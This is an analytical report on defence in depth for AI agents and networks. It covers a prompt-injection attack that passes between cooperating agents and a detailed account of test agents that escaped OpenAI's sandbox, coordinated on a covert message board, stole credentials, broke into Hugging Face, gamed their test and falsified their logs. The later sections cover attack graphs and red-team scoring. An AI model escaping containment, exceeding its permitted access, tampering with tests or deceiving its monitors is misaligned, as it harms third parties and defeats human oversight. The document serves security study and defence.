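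### Secure agents that are insecure together

CaMeL's guarantee covers one agent. Many newer systems have a main agent that gives parts of a job to other agents, using them as tools. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested whether protecting every agent with CaMeL makes such a system secure, and found that it doesn't.

Their system had three agents, all using the model GPT-5.2. The main agent could call one agent to search a database and another to send messages. The researchers asked it to send a summary of all job applicants to Julie on Slack, a workplace chat service. They had hidden an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

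The first two agents worked correctly. The database agent fetched the text without exposing it to its privileged model, and the main agent had the text summarised under the same protection. The main agent then included the summary in its request to the messaging agent. Agents treat requests as coming from their users, so the messaging agent passed the full request, including the attacker's instruction, to its own privileged model. That model planned a message to Julie and an email to the attacker.

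Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *boundary laundering*, because untrusted text becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to another. They also argue that, under a mild assumption about what users can ask for, any system of this type with more than one agent and a tool that returns untrusted data lacks the guarantee, even if each agent has it on its own. A company that approves agents one at a time therefore has the same problem as one that reviews tools one at a time.

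Their solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately. The messaging agent's privileged model would see an instruction to send a summary to Julie but not the summary itself. The researchers then extended AgentDojo to systems with several agents and tested five models from different companies:

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 12.9% |
| CaMeL for each agent separately | 0.2% |
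| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% |

An attacker who knows about boundary laundering can aim every attempt at the place where agents pass text to each other, so separate protection is less adequate than the 0.2% makes it look. In another test, separate protection stopped all five trials of an attack that needed to take over the database agent itself. Five trials are weak evidence, because the attack could have a true success rate of up to about 45% and still fail five times in a row. The defence's design is a better reason to expect it to work, since the attack needs the database agent to add a step that wasn't in its plan.

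The agents also complete fewer tasks with Multi-CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that this drop tends to shrink as models become more capable and is modest for the strongest ones. None of their tests used CaMeL's data policies, so they don't show how many more tasks would fail if a company turned those policies on.

### Assistants that need all three abilities

The main practical objection to the trifecta and the Rule of Two is that they forbid much of what people want from an assistant. A customer-service assistant has to read a stranger's message, look up an account and send a reply. If it can do only two of these, a person has to do the third.

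The company can keep all three abilities but limit each session to the records of the customer who wrote the message. A malicious customer could still control the assistant, but could only retrieve their own data. This depends on the company knowing who the customer is, so an attacker using a stolen account could still get that customer's data.

Another defense is to divide the work between sessions. One session reads the customer's message and picks from a fixed list of ten categories, such as "late delivery" or "refund". A second session gets the category, looks up the account and replies without ever seeing the message. An attacker can still make the first session pick the wrong category, but can't pass instructions to the second. If the first session wrote a summary in its own words, the instructions might survive, as they did in the attack on the three agents. But with a fixed list,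 the second session doesn't get any details that the categories don't cover.

Meta would have a person approve the action. If the assistant wrote 200 replies a day and an attack caused 1 in 10,000 of them, that person would see a malicious reply about once every 50 days, and by then would probably be approving replies without reading them. Asking for approval only of unusual actions, such as writing to a new address, would leave fewer requests to read carefully, but the company would have to decide in advance what counts as unusual.

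CaMeL suits tasks like this one, where the steps are the same each time and only the content changes. It is less suitable for open-ended work. A programming agent may need to read public documentation, see the company's private code and decide what to look up next based on what it has just read. An attacker can use any web page request to leak data by having the agent put private information into the address. The company can restrict the agent to a list of approved websites, but the EchoLeak attack sent data out through an address on such a list.

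## The July 2026 intrusion from OpenAI into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do this. They had to get through the layers of security around OpenAI's test environment first, and then through Hugging Face's own.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, the test with 898 patched flaws. To pass a task, an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a secret as proof. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

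OpenAI was involved in all three main accounts of the incident. It published its own technical report in August and, as Fortune (2026) reported, contributed to Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two of its researchers and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days. METR took no payment, but OpenAI chose which dates the researchers could study and could remove confidential details from their report.

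### Six layers and one way out

OpenAI ran each agent in a container, an enclosed environment with the tools of an ordinary computer. Agents could install software through Artifactory, a program made by the company JFrog that fetches software packages and keeps copies.

| Layer | What it was for | How it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Containers | Keeping each agent apart from the others and from the machine underneath | Two agents took control of the virtual machine around their containers on 9 July |
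| No direct internet access | Keeping agents away from outside systems | Agents got out indirectly, through the package service |
| Package service | Supplying software without letting agents contact public sites | It had several unknown flaws, and many agents shared one login |
| Outbound network rules | Refusing connections to destinations OpenAI hadn't approved | They stopped an agent on 9 July, but it then went through the package service |
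| Alerts | Warning staff about suspicious activity | OpenAI reports alerts before and after the attack on Hugging Face but none during it |
| Staff | Deciding whether to stop a test | They let a test continue in June and restarted testing in July |

An attack didn't have to pass all six. In July, agents reached the internet the day before the first container escape that OpenAI reports. They needed only one unknown flaw in the package service, because they could connect to the service and the service could connect to the internet. The ban on direct access and the network rules both relied on the package service not passing on the agents' requests. In terms of k-zero-day safety, this part of the environment couldn't withstand even one unknown flaw.

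The test also gave agents a reason to look for such a flaw. Of the 898 tasks, OpenAI found 198 that no model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. According to METR, ExploitGym's developers estimate that roughly 30% to 40% of its programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw. An agent with an impossible task and plenty of time could make progress only by cheating.

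### Two weeks of warning

Agents had been misusing the package service since at least May. On 12 May, one agent left a note in it asking other agents for a missing file. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the service to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this around the same time.

On 26 June, agents used another unknown flaw to give their shared login administrator rights. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and get into the network. The people on call advised that the test didn't have to stop. OpenAI doesn't explain why, but the alert may have seemed harmless because a hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking.

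Bejtlich's defender needs only one sign of an intruder, and OpenAI's staff had one. They noticed it within a day and understood much of it, but OpenAI writes that even on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for incidents were unaware of the message board and its significance.

The agents kept their access for about eight days, until they overloaded the service and it went down late on 4 July. Staff investigated again, found the unauthorised administrator access and took the service offline. By 6 July, they had rebuilt it, removed the shared login from new runs, blocked the routes they knew about and told JFrog about the flaw. Testing resumed on 7 July.

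The fixes blocked the routes they covered, and three attempts on 6 July to reach outside addresses failed. But just after midnight on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online, agents got out again through a different zero-day in the same service.

Like Microsoft's first SharePoint updates, the repair had closed known routes through a component that still had others. Willison (2026) pointed out in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that JFrog's release notes credit OpenAI with finding eight separate flaws in Artifactory, though some of them may not have offered a way to the internet. On 20 July, OpenAI removed Artifactory from this environment, which closed every route through it, including any still undiscovered. Doing so two weeks earlier might well have prevented the attack, but agents would have lost their usual way of installing software.

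The agents also had practice, because OpenAI had trained the research model while the earlier routes were open, and the training sometimes rewarded it for completing tasks by tampering with its surroundings. Such tampering became more common during at least one training run, and patching the package service did not remove the tendency.

Staff may have missed other signs. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* describes evidence from an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, that OpenAI's agents took over two Hugging Face accounts as early as 13 May and used them to send oddly formatted files to the company's servers. Other researchers agreed that this looked like probing but found no evidence of a break-in at that time.

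### From leaked credentials to administrator

Once outside, the agents took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to anyone, and used it as a base. Modal said its own systems remained secure.

The way into Hugging Face was through *workers*, the programs that open and process the datasets users upload. Shivam, in *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face*, explains that the agents used two weaknesses there. One let them read private files on the server, and the other let them run their own commands. OpenAI gives the times of the main steps:

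| Time (UTC) | Step |
|---|---|
| 10 July, 09:41 | An agent finds 14 working user credentials in a public dataset |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A malicious dataset makes a worker reveal private settings, including credentials |
| 11 July, 16:07 | An agent runs its first command on a worker |
| Around midnight | An agent uses a stolen credential to list about 54 connected systems |
| Early on 12 July | Agents gain control of machines in connected clusters |
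| 12 July, 22:59 | Agents join Hugging Face's private network |
| 13 July, 00:50 | Agents download private source code |

The agents probably needed the leaked credentials to complete the chain. They also tried to open their own accounts. *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, Swarm traces' reconstruction from public evidence, describes attempts to build programs that solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to block automated sign-ups. OpenAI told METR that it had seen no successful sign-up. The agents instead got in with logins that users had left in public. Cancelling those 14 credentials might only have delayed the intrusion, since agents had found six others in May.

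In all, agents ran code on 41 workers. They gained administrative access to several *clusters*, or groups of machines managed together, less than 13 hours after running code on the first worker. ZenML, a software company that analysed the incident, describes a single shared credential with full administrator rights on several clusters. The credential was a common point of failure, because stealing it once defeated the separation that was meant to limit how far an intruder could spread between those clusters.

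Some of Hugging Face's layers worked. Anzenna, a security vendor, compiled a list of them:

- A check on web addresses in datasets blocked one kind of attack, so the agents turned to files on the server itself.
- Limits on a cloud account let the agents look at the company's cloud systems but not change them.
- The main database accepted connections only from approved places, and two attempts to reach it failed.
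- A rule about automated software builds stopped the agents from running a malicious build script, although OpenAI reports that they did get the build system to send out a signal.

At least four other controls failed, including an internal database password that never changed. The controls that worked limited the damage but didn't stop the attack, because the agents could usually try something else.

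Thubron's *OpenAI's rogue AI agent did more than hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's staff ended the intrusion after about two and a half days by cutting the agents off on 13 July. Many of the agents had already stopped early on 12 July, for reasons METR couldn't establish, so the defenders were responsible for only part of the decline in activity.

The harm to customers was smaller than the access might suggest. According to a summary of Hugging Face's findings quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets apparently connected to ExploitGym and a similar test. Hugging Face found no changes to its public models or datasets.

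OpenAI didn't learn that its agents were responsible until 20 July, when its staff asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and found that Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them.

### Picking up where another agent stopped

The agents could do all this partly because they shared their work. OpenAI had meant to keep them separate, but about 1,200 of them found an improvised message board in the package service. Between 8 and 13 July, they posted more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

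No agent had to complete the chain by itself. The agent that found the 14 credentials posted them on the board. The next day, a worker exposed its private settings, and agents posted the credentials from those settings 26 minutes later. Other agents reproduced the method, and a different agent was the first to run commands on a worker. One GPT-5.6 agent read protected data using a credential it had taken from the board.

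Suppose an attack has five steps, and an agent has a 10% chance of completing any one of them before it runs out of time. An agent working alone has a 1 in 100,000 chance of completing all five. If 1,200 agents work separately, the chance that any of them succeeds is only about 1.2%. But if each agent tries one step, starting from the furthest point anyone has reached, the group needs only about 50 agents on average, or ten for each step. Keeping the agents apart was therefore an important security layer.

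Because the agents shared information, the group also lost less when one of them failed. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes agents recruiting others to end their own runs deliberately, so that the rest could learn how the test was scored. An agent that did this gave up its own task, but the group kept the information. A defender who stops one agent in such a group doesn't force the others to start over.

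Agents also left work for later agents to use. The agent that started the main message board passed its findings to another with the same task and a larger budget. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found a signing key that earlier agents had left in the package service, along with what was needed to decrypt and use it. The later agents used the key to regain administrator access. The key had been stolen nearly a week earlier, and ending the first group's runs hadn't removed what that group had gained.

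We can't tell how much the cooperation between agents sped up the attack. METR saw duplicated work and conflicts between agents, and thought some of the coordination may have distracted them from their goals. OpenAI writes that the group "successfully completed its objectives", but METR found that by 13 July the agents had not found a general way to fool the test's scoring program, which was their main aim. They did obtain private test files, which may be what OpenAI means.

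The attack was also unnecessary. Within four hours, agents had worked out how to produce the secrets that ExploitGym asks for. But they believed the scoring program would check how they had got the secrets, so instead of simply submitting them, they attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how to get around that check. METR believes OpenAI had never switched on such a check.

### What the layers had in common

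OpenAI concluded that each security objective needs "multiple, overlapping, and independent security controls". The incident supports this, since several of OpenAI's controls depended on the package service. Agents used the service to communicate despite their separate containers, to reach the internet despite the network rules, and to store keys that remained after their runs ended.

The monitoring was not fully independent either. On 19 July, agents read 956 secrets from an OpenAI system, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used these credentials, and the tool had already raised the alert that led staff to stop the tests. But an agent that breaks through one layer and finds such credentials may be able to disable the monitoring too.

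An attacker has to defeat two controls at once only if they cover the same step, such as two network blocks that each have to allow a connection. OpenAI therefore goes too far in arguing that independent controls would force a group of agents to get past the full set "simultaneously". In July, agents often got past one control, kept what they had gained and went on to the next, which independence alone doesn't prevent. OpenAI's new design does include overlapping controls, with one network block around each agent's enclosure and another around the whole cluster. It also runs risky code in separate virtual machines and restricts the supporting services.

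Overlapping controls still depend on staff responding quickly. On 19 July, staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert. In that time, agents read the 956 secrets and took full control of a machine in OpenAI's cloud. Under its new rules, OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This may prevent a repeat of June, when staff investigated the activity and then let it continue.

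### The safeguards that OpenAI had switched off

OpenAI also argues that its usual safeguards would have made a large difference. The tests ran without the filters that block dangerous cyber requests, the standard instructions telling a model to stay within limits, and a system called auto-review. Auto-review has a second model examine actions that need extra permissions and either block them or ask the user. OpenAI makes several claims about these safeguards:

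- In preliminary experiments, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record it examined from the incident.
- With the standard instructions and software around the model, attempts to break into the surrounding systems could fall to less than 1% of their previous rate. OpenAI names the software as ChatGPT's in one place and Codex's in another.
- The filters would have flagged the models' riskiest ExploitGym answers.

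The last claim is the least informative because models have to produce exploits in ExploitGym, so a filter against exploits would probably block the test itself. OpenAI had turned the filters off to measure what the models could do without them. Auto-review could be more useful in such tests if it allowed attacks on the assigned target and blocked attacks on everything else.

No outside group has published a check of these claims. METR and OpenAI had agreed to leave the effectiveness of safeguards out of the review, and METR didn't see OpenAI's report before publication. METR thought the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions but didn't test this. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike and other advisers to validate "key findings" but didn't say whether those included these claims.

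McKenzie and colleagues' experiment suggests that flagging actions in old records is also easier than stopping agents that can adapt. Some of OpenAI's agents had already learned to make the log show one command while they ran another. METR found such false entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, though the ones it noticed were small tests. A reviewer who relies on these logs could therefore approve a harmless-looking command that the agent never ran.

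OpenAI writes that it observed attempts to tamper with these records, but that none affected the logs its monitors use. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless those logs are different from the transcripts METR received. METR also had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read the transcripts. METR found no sign that the model had lied but couldn't rule it out.

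OpenAI now has other models monitor its agents' written reasoning during training and testing. It says this system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face if it had been running in July. That is plausible, since agents wrote openly about cheating. But OpenAI made this estimate knowing what had happened, and staff who got an alert two weeks before the break-in had let the test continue.

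### One attack by unusual attackers

One incident isn't enough to estimate a failure rate. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents in these tests, but they weren't independent trials because one agent's discovery could spread to hundreds of others. OpenAI also doesn't report how many earlier tests the same layers had contained. The misuse in May and June suggests that the July failure was not isolated, but it doesn't show how often such failures happen.

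We also can't work out how much each failure contributed. If staff had stopped the test on 27 June, they might have looked harder at the package service and removed it, or they might have fixed the one flaw they knew about and restarted the tests, as they did in July. The evidence fits both possibilities equally well.

The attackers had advantages that most intruders lack. They started inside OpenAI's network with permission to use the package service, OpenAI paid for their computing, and they faced no risk of arrest. But they were looking for information about a test, not trying to do as much damage as possible. Greenblatt also writes that they only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. A criminal group with similar agents would probably be quieter and might choose its targets more carefully.

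To find out how much independent layers would have helped, researchers would have to let the same agents repeatedly attack two versions of the environment, one with a shared package service and one without. OpenAI has stopped using the research model that carried out most of the attack and locked away its copies, so outsiders can't run that experiment with it.

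## How the depth of a defence is tested and scored

OpenAI discovered how many of its layers depended on the package service only after its agents had broken out through it. Researchers have tried several ways to measure a defence's depth before an attack. Some count the routes an intruder could take now, or the unknown flaws an intruder would need. Others attack the layers and record what gets through, or look at what attackers pay for an exploit chain.

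### Auditing a network's firewalls

Many organisations rely on firewalls for depth. An outer firewall lets strangers connect to a few servers, and an inner one lets only some of those servers connect to the machines that matter most. Whether this works depends on every rule in both firewalls and on the flaws in every machine those rules leave reachable. Nobody can check that manually in a network of thousands of machines.

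In *Evaluating and Strengthening Enterprise Network Security Using Attack Graphs*, Lippmann, Ingols and colleagues (2005) describe NetSPA, a program that does the checking. It draws an attack graph from the firewall rules and the results of a scan for known flaws. They tried it on three working networks of 200 to 3,400 computers, one at a military site and two at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where they worked.

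The scans typically found flaws on hundreds of machines. After accounting for firewall rules, NetSPA usually reduced these to fewer than ten "stepping stones", the machines whose flaws would let an outsider into the network. Administrators examined those few by hand and found incorrect firewall rules, servers that needed patches, and some flaws that the scanner had reported by mistake. They eventually either closed the ways in from outside or established that there weren't any.

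MIT Lincoln Laboratory's summary of the team's 2006 paper, *Validating and Restoring Defense in Depth Using Attack Graphs*, reports that firewalls in the field trials often failed to provide defence in depth because of configuration mistakes and critical unpatched flaws. In every case, a small number of changes was enough to restore it. This is some of the best evidence that small cuts exist in real networks as well as in textbook examples, although the trials covered only three networks, which the team chose partly because their administrators were willing to cooperate.

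NetSPA treats every flaw within an attacker's reach as exploitable, however difficult the exploit. This produces some false alarms but makes a result of "no route" more trustworthy, though only for the kinds of attack in the model. By 2009, the laboratory had to extend NetSPA to include attacks on programs such as browsers, where the victim's own computer fetches the hostile page. These attacks were a serious threat on a working network of 85 machines. A network that passed the earlier audit could therefore have been open to the two-step browser chain.

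### Counting flaws that nobody has found

An audit of known flaws can't show whether an attacker would need one new flaw or three to break into a network. Wang, Jajodia and colleagues (2010) proposed k-zero-day safety to measure this, and their longer paper, *k-Zero Day Safety* (2013), gives the details. For each route to the goal, the analyst counts the different unknown flaws that an attacker would have to exploit. The smallest of these counts is k. If k is 3, an attacker needs at least three different unknown flaws to reach the goal.

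The word "different" matters because an attacker can use the same flaw more than once. In the paper's first example, two machines behind a firewall run the same remote login program. Outsiders can connect to the first machine but not to the second, which is the one worth protecting. If the program has an unknown flaw, an attacker can use it to take over the first machine and then the second, so k is 1.

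Suppose the administrator now restricts remote logins on the first machine to a few approved addresses. The attacker needs another unknown flaw to get around that restriction or to enter some other way, which raises k to 2. A scan for known flaws would rate both arrangements as equally secure.

In the three-layer example, k starts at 0 because the known flaws already make complete chains. Fixing all five known flaws in one layer raises it to 1, and fixing those in the other two layers raises it to 3 if each layer runs different software. Suppose the password for the maintenance account just in front of the third layer then leaks. The attacker can start there and needs only one unknown flaw, so k falls from 3 to 1, even though nobody has discovered a new flaw and all three layers are still in place. Changing the password brings k back to 3.

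Wang and colleagues treat an attacker's existing access as a starting condition of the graph, so the analyst has to decide what to assume about leaked passwords. If the analyst assumes that none has leaked, k may come out much too high. Assuming an insider on every machine is safe, but then no network can withstand even one unknown flaw, and the administrator has nothing to act on.

The measure is useful for comparing changes whose effects are hard to guess. In one of the paper's cases, an attacker needs four unknown flaws to reach a server. Leaving an old remote-access service running on an administrator's machine opens another route, which also needs four. But if that service has a known flaw, the attacker needs only three unknown ones. Patching a known flaw on a different machine in the same network does not change k.

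Another case concerns where to put a backup of an important server. Without a backup, an attacker needs two unknown flaws. One position for the backup leaves this number unchanged, another raises it to three, and a third lowers it to one. In the third position, attackers can reach the backup's part of the network through a known flaw, and the administrator has to let the backup connect to the original. An attacker can then use a single unknown flaw in the file-sharing program on both machines to break into the backup and then the original.

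The figure of three applies to an attacker who must control both copies, for example to destroy the data. A thief needs only one copy and could still get the original with two unknown flaws.

### Depth and width

Because k depends only on the easiest route, it does not reflect how many routes there are. Wang and colleagues consider three web servers, any of which would give an attacker a way to the goal. Running different software on each does not change k, since the attacker still has to break into only one. It could even make the network less secure, because the attacker could then use an unpublished flaw in any of three programs instead of just one.

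In *Measuring and Improving the Effectiveness of Defense-in-Depth Postures*, Mell, Shook and Harang (2016) score depth and width separately. They colour the attack graph so that steps using the same weakness have the same colour. Depth, which should be high, is the smallest number of colours on any route to the goal. Width, which should be low, is the smallest number of colours whose removal would cut every route.

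Before any repairs, the three-layer example has a depth of 3 and a width of 5. If the first two layers share one of their flaws, the depth drops to 2, because an attacker can use the shared flaw to get through both. The width stays at 5, because closing every chain still means fixing every flaw in one layer. A defender who tracked only the number of fixes needed would miss the loss of depth.

Both scores and k are NP-hard to calculate exactly. Mell and colleagues report approximate methods for the scores that are fast and work well. Wang and colleagues point out that a defender often needs to know only whether k exceeds a small fixed number, such as two, which a program can check much faster.

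A more basic problem is that k counts every unknown flaw as one, whether it would take an afternoon or a year to find. Three flaws in badly written products may be easier to find than one in a good product. OpenAI's package service had at least eight flaws, and patching one would not have changed k. Wang and colleagues suggest requiring a higher k when more zero-days are in circulation, as they seemed to be in August 2026. The best-funded attackers can overcome even a k of 4. The Stuxnet worm, which attacked industrial control systems, spread with the help of four zero-days, and Operation Triangulation also used four.

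Probabilities could in principle replace the equal weights. But Kordy and colleagues note that calculating the probability of success in an attack tree requires either further assumptions, such as that all the basic steps are independent, or a more complicated method. Assuming independence is a problem when measuring depth, because depth depends largely on how independent the layers are.

Wang and colleagues did not test k against real attacks. That would require detailed configurations of many networks and records of the attacks on them, and they knew of no such data. We therefore don't know how much less often intruders succeed against a network with a k of 3 than against one with a k of 1.

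### Replaying old chains

A company can test a new layer of a product's defences against attacks that worked before. Apple did this with a protection it introduced in 2025 for its newest phones, which its security engineers describe in the post *Memory Integrity Enforcement*. The protection builds on *memory tagging*, in which the processor attaches a small secret label to each block of memory and to each reference a program holds to that block. If a bug makes the program use a reference on the wrong block, the labels usually don't match and the processor stops the program. Many memory-corruption exploits depend on this kind of misuse.

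Apple's engineers took real chains that attackers had used against earlier iPhones and tried to make them work with the protection on. They could not rebuild any of the chains, even when they substituted other bugs. This is better evidence than rerunning the old exploits, because a real attacker would also look for substitutes.

According to The Eclectic Light Company's *Will Macs get Apple's new memory protection?* (2025), Apple argues that breaking a chain at an early step will force attackers to redevelop all of it. An early break doesn't do this by itself, because an attacker who loses a renderer exploit can usually find another and keep the old sandbox escape. Apple's argument is stronger here because the same protection covers the kernel and many other programs, so several links of an old chain may stop working together. But because they share this protection, a general way around its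 labels could restore several links at once.

The replayed chains were also written for phones without memory tagging, so the people who wrote them had no reason to avoid it, whereas later attackers do. The security company Calif repeats Apple's claim that the protection disrupts every public chain against modern iOS, but in 2026 it announced its own chain against a Mac with Apple's M5 processor. The part of its post quoted in *Memory Integrity Enforcement Exploit*, on Michael Tsai's blog, describes two flaws and several techniques that took an ordinary user to full control of the machine with the kernel's protection switched on. Mythos Preview helped find the flaws and write the exploit.

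Calif's chain is consistent with Apple's result. It starts from an account on a Mac, whereas the spyware chains had to get into a phone from outside, and it still took two flaws. Replaying old chains can show a company whether it has closed the routes attackers previously favoured, but Calif's chain shows how little a replay can establish about new attacks.

### Attacks that several products miss

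Replaying chains tests one new layer, but a company that already has an email filter, a web filter and antivirus software wants to know which attacks get past all three. Testing each product separately can't show this. Suppose that out of 1,000 attacks, the email filter misses 200 and the antivirus software misses 300. The number that get past both could be anything from 0 to 200, and will be about 60 if the two products miss attacks independently. If it is 200, the antivirus software adds nothing, because it misses every attack the filter misses.

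In *Measuring Drive-by Download Defense in Depth*, Boggs, Du and Stolfo proposed a way to count the attacks that actually get past every security product a company uses. A *drive-by download* installs malicious software when somebody merely visits a web page. One such attack may involve an email with a link, network traffic and a program file, and each product examines only one of these. Boggs and colleagues linked all the pieces from the same attack to get this count, and could also work out how many more attacks the company would catch by adding another product.

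*Towards Practical Measures of Security* applied this approach to more than 40 products, using attacks that arrived in ordinary spam. Some layers were redundant and others complementary. The researchers concluded that companies need defence in depth even against attackers who have not singled them out. The number of products is a poor measure of protection, however, because a company could buy several redundant ones and gain very little.

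Columbia University IDS Lab, which shares the drive-by download data, collected them in spring 2012, so the products and attacks are long out of date. The method is still current, but it has two gaps. It doesn't count attacks that neither the products nor the researchers recognise. Also, spammers who send everybody the same message don't adapt it to one company's filters, whereas McKenzie and colleagues' attack on AI filters succeeded because it dealt with each layer in turn.

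### Starting behind the first layer

Red teams do adjust. They can also measure something that attack graphs and product tests leave out, which is whether anybody notices.

In an advisory of February 2023, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, described one such exercise, which a large organisation with several sites had requested the year before. CISA's team got in with phishing emails, moved to a misconfigured server, and from there took over a *domain controller*, a machine that manages accounts for the whole network. Using forged credentials, the team spread to other sites and reached workstations connected to the organisation's most sensitive systems. A request for a second proof of identity kept the team out of one of these systems, and it ran out of time before trying its plan for another.

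Although CISA considered the organisation's security programme mature, the organisation never detected the team, even when the team tried to provoke a response. At least one layer held, but detection, which does much to multiply the protection that layers provide, contributed nothing, and better patching alone would not have corrected that.

Some red teams skip the first layer. In this kind of test, called an *assumed breach*, the organisation gives them an ordinary employee's laptop or password and they see how far they can get. This saves a great deal of work. To be 95% confident that a layer lets through at most 1 attack in 100, testers need about 300 attempts without a success. Testing three such layers one at a time, starting just in front of each, takes about 900 attempts, compared with about three million to test the whole stack from outside.

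The saving, however, depends on testers being as well equipped as an intruder who has broken through the earlier layers and may have picked up passwords, maps and keys on the way. OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's internal systems with credentials they had taken from its workers. With a stack of filters, testers should try the attacks that got past the first filter on the second, because those are the ones the second will have to stop.

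Red teams are also expensive. Lippmann and colleagues called them very effective at finding weaknesses but slow and labour-intensive, and warned that they can disrupt the systems they test. An organisation may therefore run one exercise a year and learn about a single route through a network that changes within a month. AI agents could make the exercises cheap enough to repeat after every large change to the network, provided the organisation can keep the agents from attacking anyone else.

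### What a chain costs

Exploit prices offer a rough check on a defence's depth without access to anyone's network. If each layer makes an attacker do more work, a chain through several layers should cost more than an exploit for one of them.

Apple says in a post, quoted at length in TidBITS's *Memory Integrity Enforcement Bolsters iPhone Security* (2025), that the spyware used against iPhones relies on chains costing millions of dollars. Apple's rewards for researchers are consistent with those prices. In October 2025, it doubled its top reward to $2 million, plus possible bonuses, for a chain comparable to such spyware. It pays much less for a part that doesn't connect to the rest.

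A reward measures how much Apple is willing to pay to learn of a chain, not how much the chain costs to build. Apple may raise it because chains have become harder to find, because rival buyers are offering more, or because it wants to advertise its confidence. Market prices reflect the same mix of causes, and they are also a poor guide to the cost of each attack. If a company spends $3 million on a chain and sells its use to 30 customers, each could pay as little as $100,000.

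Changes in what attackers do are harder to dismiss as evidence. Dumitraș (2014) found that the share of known flaws attackers exploited fell noticeably after the release of Internet Explorer 7 and Adobe Reader 10, both of which introduced a sandbox. He also mentions anecdotal signs that criminals were starting to run short of exploits. A fall in two separate products makes coincidence less likely. But Internet Explorer 7 also dropped several old features attackers could have used, so the sandbox doesn't account for the whole fall, and some attackers may have moved to other programs.

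Prices also lag behind technology, so a reward that reflected the difficulty of building a chain in 2025 may overstate it a year later. Mythos Preview's help with Calif's chain suggests that chains are taking less work to build.

### Putting the argument in writing

A *safety case* is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Its authors can't simply list the layers. If they claim that three layers each stop 99 attacks in 100 and multiply the rates, a reviewer should ask for several things:

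- a list of everything the layers share, including logins, software, suppliers, training data and the staff who answer alarms, with the effect of losing each item;
- the results of each layer on attacks that had already got past the layers before it;
- tests by people who know the design, can see where they were stopped and can try again;
- the time that staff took to stop an attack once an alarm had sounded;
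- the changes that would make the case out of date, such as a new tool, a new route to the internet or a more capable model.

The second item would remove the need to prove independence. If the first layer passes 1 attack in 100, and the second passes 1 in 10 of those, then 1 in 1,000 gets past both, however much the two layers have in common. This figure is less impressive than 1 in 10,000, but it is measured. It still applies only to the attacks in the test, and as Butler and Finelli showed for aircraft software, no practical amount of testing can support a claim of extremely rare failure.

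Rejecting a claim of depth is much easier for a reviewer than proving one is for the defender. One route in an accurate attack graph, one red team that reaches the goal or one flaw that opens two layers is enough to disprove the claim. A high k, a failed replay or a high price can't prove it, because each leaves out attacks that somebody may try next. Repeated attacks on the complete system by informed testers come closest to proof, since they also test shared parts that nobody has listed. Even then, the results support the claim only against attackers about as capable as the testers, and only until the system changes.
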